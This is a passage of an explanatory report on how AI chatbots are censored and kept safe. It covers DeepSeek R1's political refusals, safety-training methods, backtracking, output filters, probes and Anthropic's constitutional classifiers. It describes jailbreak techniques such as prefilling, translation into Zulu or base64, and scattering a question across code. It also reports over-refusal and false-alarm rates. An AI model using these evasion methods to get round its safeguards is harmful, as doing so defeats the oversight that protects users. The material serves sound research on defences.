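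The result also depends on how researchers look for censorship. The 70-billion-parameter version of R1, one of the smaller models, censored almost nothing in Naseh and colleagues' test, but Rager and colleagues found many refusals on Chinese politics in it. Rager and colleagues' program searched for forbidden topics by repeatedly prompting the model to list more of them, instead of using a fixed set of questions.

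An observer also has to decide what counts as censorship. Of R1's 10,030 censored answers, 97 percent were stock passages praising China or repeating the official position, rather than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) points to a subtler form, in which the answer omits material that appears in the reasoning R1 writes out first. On nearly all of the 99 heavily censored topics in that comparison, the reasoning contained more keywords related to the question than the answer did. Reasoning is often longer than the answer, which could account for part of the gap, but someone looking only for refusals would miss any such omissions.

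This check is unavailable for models without open weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, a 2026 paper, concludes that outsiders cannot observe where trained behavior ends and external filtering begins in such systems. Codes and traffic can still identify many individual stops, but not what the model would have written without the filter.

### When both layers cover the same subject

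DeepSeek's filter withdraws answers about Tiananmen Square, but R1 also tends to avoid the subject even without the filter. In January 2025, Rager and Bau (*Auditing AI Bias*, 2025) asked R1 about the 1989 protests, and it replied that it did not know how to approach the question. When they started its reasoning with the words "I know this" and let it continue, it described the protesters' demands, martial law and casualties estimated to be in the thousands.

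In a second experiment, they started R1's reasoning with a statement about training that forbade sensitive topics, followed by the beginning of a numbered list. In English, R1 filled in the list with the Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang, among others. In Chinese, it wrote broader entries, such as any misconduct involving the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

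The first experiment shows that R1 refused even though it had learned about the events. The second is weaker evidence, because a model could produce a plausible list from general knowledge of Chinese censorship. The researchers did not supply the list, but their opening told the model that forbidden topics existed, and the question was about Tiananmen Square. Rager and Bau acknowledge that they do not fully understand the causal connection between such lists and the model's behavior.

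R1's reasoning is another clue. Rager and colleagues later found that when the 70-billion-parameter version refused, it had almost always ended its reasoning as soon as it started. In a balanced set of 300 answers, 96 percent of the refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60 percent of the answers with empty reasoning were refusals. The other 40 percent included short replies to harmless questions and long replies that followed the official line.

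When safety training and an output filter both cover a subject, the same question can have different outcomes on different days. The user sees a refusal if the model declines, but if the model starts to answer, the filter may withdraw the text. Identifying the layer that stopped one answer therefore explains only that attempt.

### Keywords or meaning

Once the evidence points to a filter, an observer may ask whether it matches particular words or judges meaning. Ablove and colleagues submitted names and phrases from the blocked questions, alone and in combination. Every question blocked at the input, or by Baidu-Chat during the search, contained at least one combination that triggered the filter by itself.

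That fits a keyword list, but a classifier that judges meaning might also flag a bare phrase about Tiananmen Square in 1989. The differences between languages are stronger evidence for a keyword list, because a filter that judged meaning should treat translations much more alike. At the input stage, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English.

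Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* concludes that DeepSeek's filter reacts to meaning rather than keywords, especially to lasting organizations and challenges to those in power. In November 2025, Gazzetta's testers asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions about labor rights in Traditional Chinese, framing the same content in different ways. DeepSeek deleted text that said workers needed independent unions linked across factories, but let through text about factory-wide strikes and collective bargaining. The word "strike" could pass or fail depending on the context.

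The paired examples make this plausible, but they don't rule out keywords. The two passages about workers differ in their words as well as their meaning, so a keyword list that included "independent trade unions" would also treat them differently. Gazzetta gives no counts. If each of two wordings had a 50 percent chance of deletion, a single trial of each would produce a deletion followed by a pass a quarter of the time.

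Both findings may be right, since they concern different parts of the system. Ablove and colleagues' strongest evidence for keywords is about input filters in March 2025, while Gazzetta watched answers disappear eight months later. A service can also use both methods, as Google's separate codes for listed terms and safety judgments suggest. A better test would vary the suspect words and the meaning separately, and repeat every version often enough to compare rates.

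## Training the model to decline or to answer safely

Before safety training, a language model refuses very few requests, because it has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, and a harmful request is just more text to continue. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two small models 330 harmful instructions. Without safety training, Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69 percent of them and Google's Gemma-7B to 85 percent. The figures were 0 and 2 percent for the versions the companies had trained for use in chatbots. The instructions were plain requests, though, with no jailbreak.

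### Examples and ratings

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests, some of them dangerous, and pair each with a good answer, such as a polite refusal to explain how to break into a house. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the good answer more probable, given the request and the tokens before it.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a rating, or reward, for each. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. That second model supplies the rewards. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers can also have an AI model rate the answers, which saves human labor, or split a written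 policy into clauses and score each answer against every clause.

For a request x, reinforcement learning tries to increase

J(θ) = Σ P_θ(y | x) × r(x, y)

θ stands for the model's parameters and y for one possible answer. P_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model writes that answer, r(x, y) is the reward for it, and Σ means the sum over all possible answers. J is the average reward the model would receive if it answered the same request many times. No one can compute J exactly, so the model writes a few answers to each of many requests, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable.

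Because J is an average, it can be very high even when the model still has a small probability of writing some harmful answer. An answer the model almost never writes has almost no effect on J, so training does little to change how that answer would continue.

### Reasoning over a written policy

Ratings show a model which answers were good but not the rule behind them. For its o1 and o3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, OpenAI added a method called deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Developers attach the relevant part of the safety policy to a request and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. Another model, also given the policy, discards unsafe results. The developers then train on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the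 request, so the model has to learn what the policy contains to reproduce the reasoning.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a later paper on the method, prints the instructions it used with a Qwen model. The model must cite only the policy passages that apply and decide whether to refuse, comply or give a safe partial answer. It is also told to treat the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user".

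The wording of a request can still mislead a model that reasons about a policy. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 two questions seeking the same technical details about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first was worded like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The second began with "Tell me how to light" the charge, and o3 refused in one line. o3 had been trained to judge the user's apparent intent, but a fireworks technician and a bomb maker can ask the same question.

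### Rewarding the answer instead of judging the request

OpenAI's safe-completion training is meant to fix this problem. The example answers now demonstrate three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request, a general answer without operational detail where the policy restricts a subject, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for an answer is

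r = h × s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example by explaining a risk or suggesting a lawful way to reach the same goal.

Invented scores for a question about how thieves steal cars show the effect:

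| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions for a particular car | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overview of well-known methods | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

A reward based only on whether the model refused would give the second and third answers the same score. Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero earns no reward, however helpful it is. But a gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a small loss in safety. An overview with slightly too much detail might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the fully compliant overview's. Whether training pushes a model toward such answers depends on how strictly the safety scorer treats borderline cases.

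OpenAI also had to rewrite its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model refused any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or anything closely resembling one. The new test is whether the answer would make harmful action materially easier, so a broad overview of car thieves' methods is acceptable. But if a user expresses an intent to cause harm, for example by writing "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

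Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt. They compared two models that resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many other ways too.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety was about the same on other requests, except for a small decline on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones, but it is impossible to tell how much of that gain came from the new training and how much from other improvements.

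The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious requests in the controlled pair. The researchers scored helpfulness only for answers already judged safe, so the gain does not come from unsafe answers. It is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety information 2. A model that only added some advice to every refusal would therefore gain a full point.

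Human reviewers provide better evidence because they did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model wrote each answer. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they judged 90 percent of the controlled safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the matching refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. Safe-completion training therefore made answers much more helpful but only slightly safer, and the reviewers still judged about one in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe.

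The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

### What newer models show

Safe completions are now standard at OpenAI, which trained all its GPT-5 models this way. OpenAI now uses the term as a main heading in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for the GPT-6.1 Terra model, has separate headings for safe completions in general, for users under 18, and for tasks in which the model takes actions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work by other researchers who train models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

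In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the "safe completion rate" is the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions do not break the safety policies. The name can mislead, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, as it would on "not_unsafe", the nearly identical measure OpenAI used for the earlier GPT-5.2. The rate therefore has to be read alongside a measure of over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

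OpenAI runs these tests without filters or other safeguards, so they measure only the training layer. On jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

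A newer model can refuse less reliably than its predecessor, however. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although comparable early versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness.

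Anthropic's recent results are also uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless answers to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of over-refusal among recent models. But it found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the system prompt in its own app, but developers who call the models directly don't automatically get that correction. Anthropic describes the results for Mythos 5.1 as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

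### Repeated attempts and unfamiliar requests

Even a model that refuses reliably in tests may answer on another attempt, because the software picks tokens partly at random. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on small models that the researchers had trained. When the software always picked the most probable token, their version of Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 5.2 percent of harmful prompts. With ordinary random sampling, the figure rose to 14.4 percent. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, the model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66 percent of the prompts.

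If every prompt carried the same risk p on each attempt, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.144 and n = 10, that is 79 percent. The measured rate is lower, at 66 percent, because the model refuses some prompts almost every time and is much less reliable on others. An average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent user can get on the subject where the model is weakest. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a stricter test, in which automated attackers adapt their messages over several turns and the model succeeds only if it withstands all n attempts.

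Safety training data cannot cover every request. Zhang and colleagues point out that safety examples are often few and mostly in English, whereas a model learns to read many languages and encodings during its initial training. Earlier researchers had jailbroken GPT-4 by translating harmful requests into Zulu or writing them in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could understand the requests but had not learned to refuse them in those forms.

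Developers now try to measure how well refusals carry over to attacks not used in training. In OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied any of the training data. This is a fairer test than reusing familiar attacks, but it still covers only attacks that someone has already devised.

### The first few tokens

An influential 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues argued that refusals are fragile because safety training had mostly changed the opening of an answer in the chat models they tested. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 percent of the time. When the researchers forced the version without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent. This opening was effective even without safety training because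 ordinary text rarely follows it with harmful instructions.

When an attacker supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to more than half. This technique is called prefilling, and attackers can use it directly on any service that lets them write the start of the model's answer. In other jailbreaks, attackers search for odd-looking text that, when added to a request, makes the model itself begin with something like "Sure, here is".

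This is because people who write example answers don't naturally start a bomb recipe and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning also rarely penalizes the model for continuing a harmful opening, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes one. In the formula for J, answers with harmful openings have probabilities close to zero.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This made the models more resistant to several attacks, and later researchers have taken the idea further. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with training in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training, which also made the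 models more resistant to prefilling.

Models may already contain much of the information they need to recover. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examined the model's internal state at that point. The longer a harmful answer was, the more clearly the model's state differed from its state during a harmless one. This difference was much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens.

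The refusals of current models are not necessarily as shallow as Llama 2's, but the problem has not disappeared. Anthropic still measures susceptibility to prefilling, and found Claude Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6.

### Abandoning a bad start

If a model starts a harmful answer and then refuses, the harmful beginning stays on the screen. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained models to retract it using a method called backtracking. When the model produces a special reset token, the service discards the part of the answer before the token and keeps only what comes after.

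The researchers first built examples from pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request. They cut the unsafe answer off at a point where a safety classifier already flagged it, then trained the model to continue with the reset token and the safe answer. They did not train it on the unsafe fragment, since that would have made such fragments more likely. After this stage alone, the Llama model reset in only 0.2 percent of its answers to the safety prompts. They then used DPO to teach the model to prefer resetting over finishing an unsafe answer, and to prefer a finished safe answer over an unnecessary reset. After that, it reset in about half of its answers.

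Backtracking reduced the Llama model's unsafe answers from 5.2 to 1.5 percent without making it less helpful on a general test. It also reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 85 to 2.6 percent. But another attack, which generates long, human-style jailbreak prompts, still succeeded 37 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues write that none of their models came close to adequate protection against jailbreaks.

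The model sometimes reset after a harmless beginning, which is a false alarm. On the safety prompts, users would have waited about a second longer on average for the first word that wasn't later discarded. In ordinary use, the model hardly ever reset.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) addresses a different problem. An earlier method of producing backtracking examples had badly damaged the quality of a model's ordinary answers. The new method starts from a complete, good answer by the model itself, so the developers know exactly where the model should go back to and how it should continue. This method preserved answer quality.

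Backtracking looks a lot like a withdrawal by a filter, since in both cases a partial answer disappears and something else replaces it. But in backtracking, the model that wrote the text also rejects it, and the rejected text stays in the model's input while it writes the replacement. The model can therefore write a new response to the request, whereas a filter shows everyone the same stock message.

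The user sees none of this if the service waits for the complete answer before showing it, as Zhang and colleagues assumed. If the service streams each token as it arrives, the app has to remove text that the user may already have read. Someone watching a chatbot delete half an answer can't tell from the screen whether a separate filter or the model's own reset token caused it.

### Drafting, checking and then replying

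A model can also check its planned answer before it starts to reply. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a hidden summary of the answer they would give, check it against safety policies, and only then reply, a method they call "Answer-Then-Check". A jailbreak can disguise a dangerous request as a story or a research project, but the danger is often easier to recognize in the answer than in the request.

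To train the models, the researchers needed harmful answers to summarize. Most models refuse to write these, so the researchers used Dolphin, a model trained without refusals. Other models wrote the summaries and the safety checks. The full dataset has about 80,000 examples, but a model trained on only 500 of them did nearly as well.

Cao and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B on seven kinds of jailbreak and on plain harmful requests. The table gives averages over all eight conditions, as judged by a classifier that was not used in the training.

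| Version | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|
| Original model | 65% |
| Original model with an output filter, Llama Guard | 87% |
| Trained to draft and check, from examples | 96% |
| Trained to draft and check, with reinforcement learning | 99.6% |

These figures don't show that training beats filtering in general, since the filter was an open model with 8 billion parameters, not the kind of system a large company would build for its own products. The results also depend a good deal on which classifier judges the answers. Under one adaptive attack, Llama Guard classified about 30 percent of the example-trained model's answers as unsafe, while the other classifier flagged only 10 percent.

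Over-refusal fell slightly. The original model answered 94 percent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the two trained versions answered 97 and 99 percent. But the trained versions' average scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge dropped by 2 to 4 points.

Writing the draft takes time, so a similarly trained Qwen model needed 77 seconds instead of 58 to complete a mathematics test set. It was much faster than the original model on harmful requests, because it stopped after a short draft and a refusal, while the original often wrote at great length. Cao and colleagues also trained a version that avoids most of the delay by skipping the draft on ordinary questions.

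The hidden draft may contain dangerous material. The service can remove the draft before sending the answer, but a product that displays its model's reasoning would expose it. Cao and colleagues also rewarded safe drafts during reinforcement learning, and the drafts became much safer. Safer drafts are less risky to show, but if the draft is already a refusal, there is little left for the check to catch, and the protection again depends on the model's first response to the request.

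| Method | What judges the text | When the user can see the rejected text | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A separate output filter | Before the app removes it | Usually a stock message |
| Backtracking | The model, while writing | If the service streams it before the reset | A new answer from the model |
| Answer-Then-Check | The model, after a short draft | If the service displays the draft | An answer or refusal from the model |

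In both trained methods, the same parameters produce the text and check it, so a message that misleads the model about what it is writing may also make the check fail. A separate filter may avoid this weakness.

### What training adds to a filter

The best argument for safety training is that it can shape how the model answers, whereas the filters described so far can only let text through or stop it. A person who asks about medication doses after several messages about hopelessness needs a different reply from a nurse who asks the same question. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra include conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole, and the model has to detect it and respond in a way that calms the situation.

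For someone in distress, a stock message may be the worst available reply. Cao and colleagues added 524 examples of supportive answers about self-harm to their training data, then compared the results on 153 test prompts, including some disguised by jailbreaks. Two AI judges preferred the trained Llama model's answer to a plain refusal about 95 percent of the time. They preferred it to the original model with a filter about 83 percent of the time. (A service can also have a second model rewrite a flagged answer, but that adds another step.)

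Training can also teach a model to answer the harmless part of a mixed request. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full. GPT-5 withheld the dangerous figures but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier. A filter applied to o3's answer could have removed the figures only by removing the whole answer.

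Safety training remains in an open-weight model after someone downloads it, as R1's political censorship did, while a company's filters do not. This protects people who use the model without changing it, but does much less against someone who can train it further. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent after six small updates to its parameters. They also designed a form of further training that limits how much the opening tokens of the model's answers can change, which preserves more of the refusals. A company can impose this method on customers who customize a model through its service, but someone with a downloaded copy can leave it out.

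## Building a filter outside the model

Companies build filters in four main ways, which differ in cost and in the mistakes they tend to make.

The simplest is a word list. A program searches the text for forbidden terms.

A trained classifier is usually a small language model that developers have trained further on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each text a score, and the service flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

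Developers can build a filter without training a classifier by giving a general-purpose language model written rules and asking it whether a text breaks them. They can rewrite the rules at any time, but the model has to process them along with every text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compared three filters of this kind, all based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks and added fewer refusals of ordinary requests. They also needed less computing, probably in part because the model was smaller.

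A probe works from the model's internal activity instead of the text. While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t stands for the activations at token t, w for the weights and b for a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

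The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes often detect a problem earlier than classifiers that read the text.

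In preliminary experiments, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that probes outperformed specialized safety classifiers and much larger general-purpose models used as reviewers. But a developer who rents a model through another company's service normally can't see its activations, so can't build a probe.

| Kind of filter | Added computing | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Almost none | A listed word in a harmless context, such as a news report | A paraphrase, a translation or a code |
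| Trained classifier | A fraction of the main model's | Harmless text close to a forbidden subject | Harm in a form unlike the training examples |
| Language model with written rules | High if the model is large | Harmless text that a vague rule seems to cover | A disguise that also misleads the reviewing model |
| Probe | Almost none | Harmless science questions | Harmful text that produces ordinary-looking activations |

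### DeepSeek's keyword list and reviewing model

DeepSeek's filter combines a word list with a language model that applies written rules. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper on its R1 model, describes the filter and prints the rules.

After each round of conversation, the service compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it puts the message and R1's answer into a prompt with eleven safety standards and sends it to V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model. V3 writes an analysis, followed by the numbers of any standards the answer breaks, or −1 if it breaks none. The service then decides whether to retract the dialogue.

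The keyword list saves money because V3 reviews only some conversations. But it also means V3 never reviews a harmful answer if the user's message contained no listed word.

Besides covering weapons and self-harm, the standards forbid answers that predict earthquakes, explain how to get around network restrictions, or promise to ship items that the chatbot cannot ship. They also require V3 to check for signs that a user has manipulated the model, and to ignore any disclaimer attached to unsafe content. They don't mention Tiananmen Square or Taiwan. The closest they come is requiring compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", and V3 has to work out what those policies are.

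A review that starts after the answer is finished would explain why Li could read long English answers for a second or two before they disappeared. It would not explain why a list of Nobel laureates vanished when it reached the name "Liu". Ablove and colleagues also recorded DeepSeek answers that stopped partway through. The keyword list applies to the user's message, and the published procedure includes no check on an unfinished answer, so either DeepSeek had another filter or its description leaves out a step.

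DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this filter in 2025. Its staff wrote 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 subjects, such as drug manufacturing and workplace ethics, and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. For the jailbreak test, they combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o sorted the answers into three groups: unsafe answers, rejections, and safe answers that addressed the question and warned of the risks. The last column below shows the third group, calculated by subtracting the first two from the total.

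| R1 in 2025 | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain questions, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Jailbreaks, no filter | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Jailbreaks, with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

For every hundred plain questions, the filter replaced about 17 unsafe answers and about 5 safe ones with rejections. Nearly a quarter of its additional rejections were therefore false alarms, even though every question was on a sensitive subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 10.7 percent of the same questions and rejected only 3.6 percent, so a safe answer was possible for many of the questions that DeepSeek rejected.

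R1's own training gave little protection against jailbreaks, so R1 depended almost entirely on the filter. V3 depended on it less, and its rate of unsafe answers rose only to 36.4 percent without the filter. But the jailbreak test may have been easy for the filter, because DeepSeek attached its templates to existing questions, which probably left many of the keywords visible. An attacker who rewrote or encoded the question might have avoided the review.

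### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic also starts from written rules, but it uses them to train classifiers. Sharma and colleagues call these rules a constitution, though they are separate from the document of the same name that describes how Claude should behave. The rules list forbidden categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. Listing the permitted categories helps the classifier learn where the boundary lies.

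The researchers gave the constitution to a model that had not been trained to refuse and had it write questions for every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, inserting them into known jailbreaks, and having a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless material from contractors. Developers can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating a new set of examples.

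One classifier was trained to check the user's message and another to check the answer. The output classifier gives a new score at every token, and the service stops sending text once a score crosses a threshold. The output classifier therefore has to judge an answer before the answer is complete.

Each training answer has a single label, y, which is 1 if the whole text is harmful and 0 if it is not. At every token t, the classifier predicts that label from the text so far. Training reduces the total error over all T tokens:

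L = Σ error(y, p_t), for t = 1 to T

(The full formula has a second term, which maintains the classifier's ability to predict the next token.) At first, p_t was the score at token t. Over the first three-quarters of training, the researchers gradually replaced it with the highest score so far, because a service that has stopped an answer cannot undo that decision. With this change, a single high score in a harmless answer counts as an error at every later token, so the classifier learns to avoid brief false alarms.

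Sharma and colleagues then offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

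One report seemed to succeed because a fault in the service let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm. Even a perfect classifier would not have stopped those tokens.

However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have offered it to the public. The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. On jailbreaks that differed from the training examples, it cut the success rate from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 percent more computation.

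Those figures come from automated tests, while the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype. The paper therefore does not show that one system had both the prototype's resistance to skilled attackers and the later version's low refusal rate. Wider coverage also raised the false alarm rate, which was about 1.74 percent for the improved method with a constitution for all four kinds of weapon.

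### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

An error rate of one or two percent sounds small, but harmful answers are rare. Suppose a chatbot writes a million answers and one in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful answers and 999,000 harmless ones. A filter that detects 95 percent of the harmful answers and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones will raise

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 correct alarms

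0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 false alarms

Only about 9 percent of the alarms are correct. If the service withdraws every flagged answer, more than ten users lose a harmless answer for each harmful one it removes. In general, if h is the share of answers that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

In this example, f would have to fall to about 0.095 percent for half the alarms to be correct. Better detection would hardly help, because catching every harmful answer would add only 50 correct alarms.

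A second check helps much more. Suppose another filter with the same error rates reviews only the 10,940 flagged answers, and that the two filters make their mistakes independently. It would flag about 903 of the harmful answers again but only 100 of the harmless ones, so about 90 percent of the final alarms would be correct. It would also miss about 47 harmful answers that the first filter caught. Real filters do worse because the same texts tend to mislead both, so a second filter works best when it makes different mistakes from the first.

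### A cheap check on everything and a closer look at the rest

Cunningham and colleagues built Anthropic's 2026 system along these lines, but they first had to fix a weakness in the older classifiers, which judged the question and the answer separately. Some attackers scattered fragments of a forbidden question across a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless when judged without the question.

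These disguises also made the model less capable. Under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. It cost 50% more than the two older classifiers combined. To save money, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of it, so only about a tenth of the traffic reached the larger one. In the final version, a probe replaced the smaller classifier.

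Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph, with only one later becoming dangerous. A probe trained to predict the conversation's final label at every token would give that paragraph an intermediate harm score. In training, the researchers therefore gave more weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score was highest, so it could give the opening a low score with little penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not raise an alarm.

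When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the service sends the conversation to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the raw scores, before σ turns them into probabilities:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The combination works well because the probe and the classifier give the same result less often than two text classifiers do. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the pair let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

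Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
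| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is clear. The probe sent only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system used roughly a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. The robustness ranking is much less certain, because the counts are so small that one additional serious jailbreak against the final system would have put it below both of the other exchange systems.

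Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. But the rules of such a contest affect the result. No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the system with two exchange classifiers, although experts working outside the contest with automated tools did.

The researchers measured the 0.05 percent in December 2025 by running the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it stop anything. The figure includes both correct and false alarms. It applies to a narrow set of weapons subjects, and Anthropic soon needed to cover much more.

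### Harmless requests stopped in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions.

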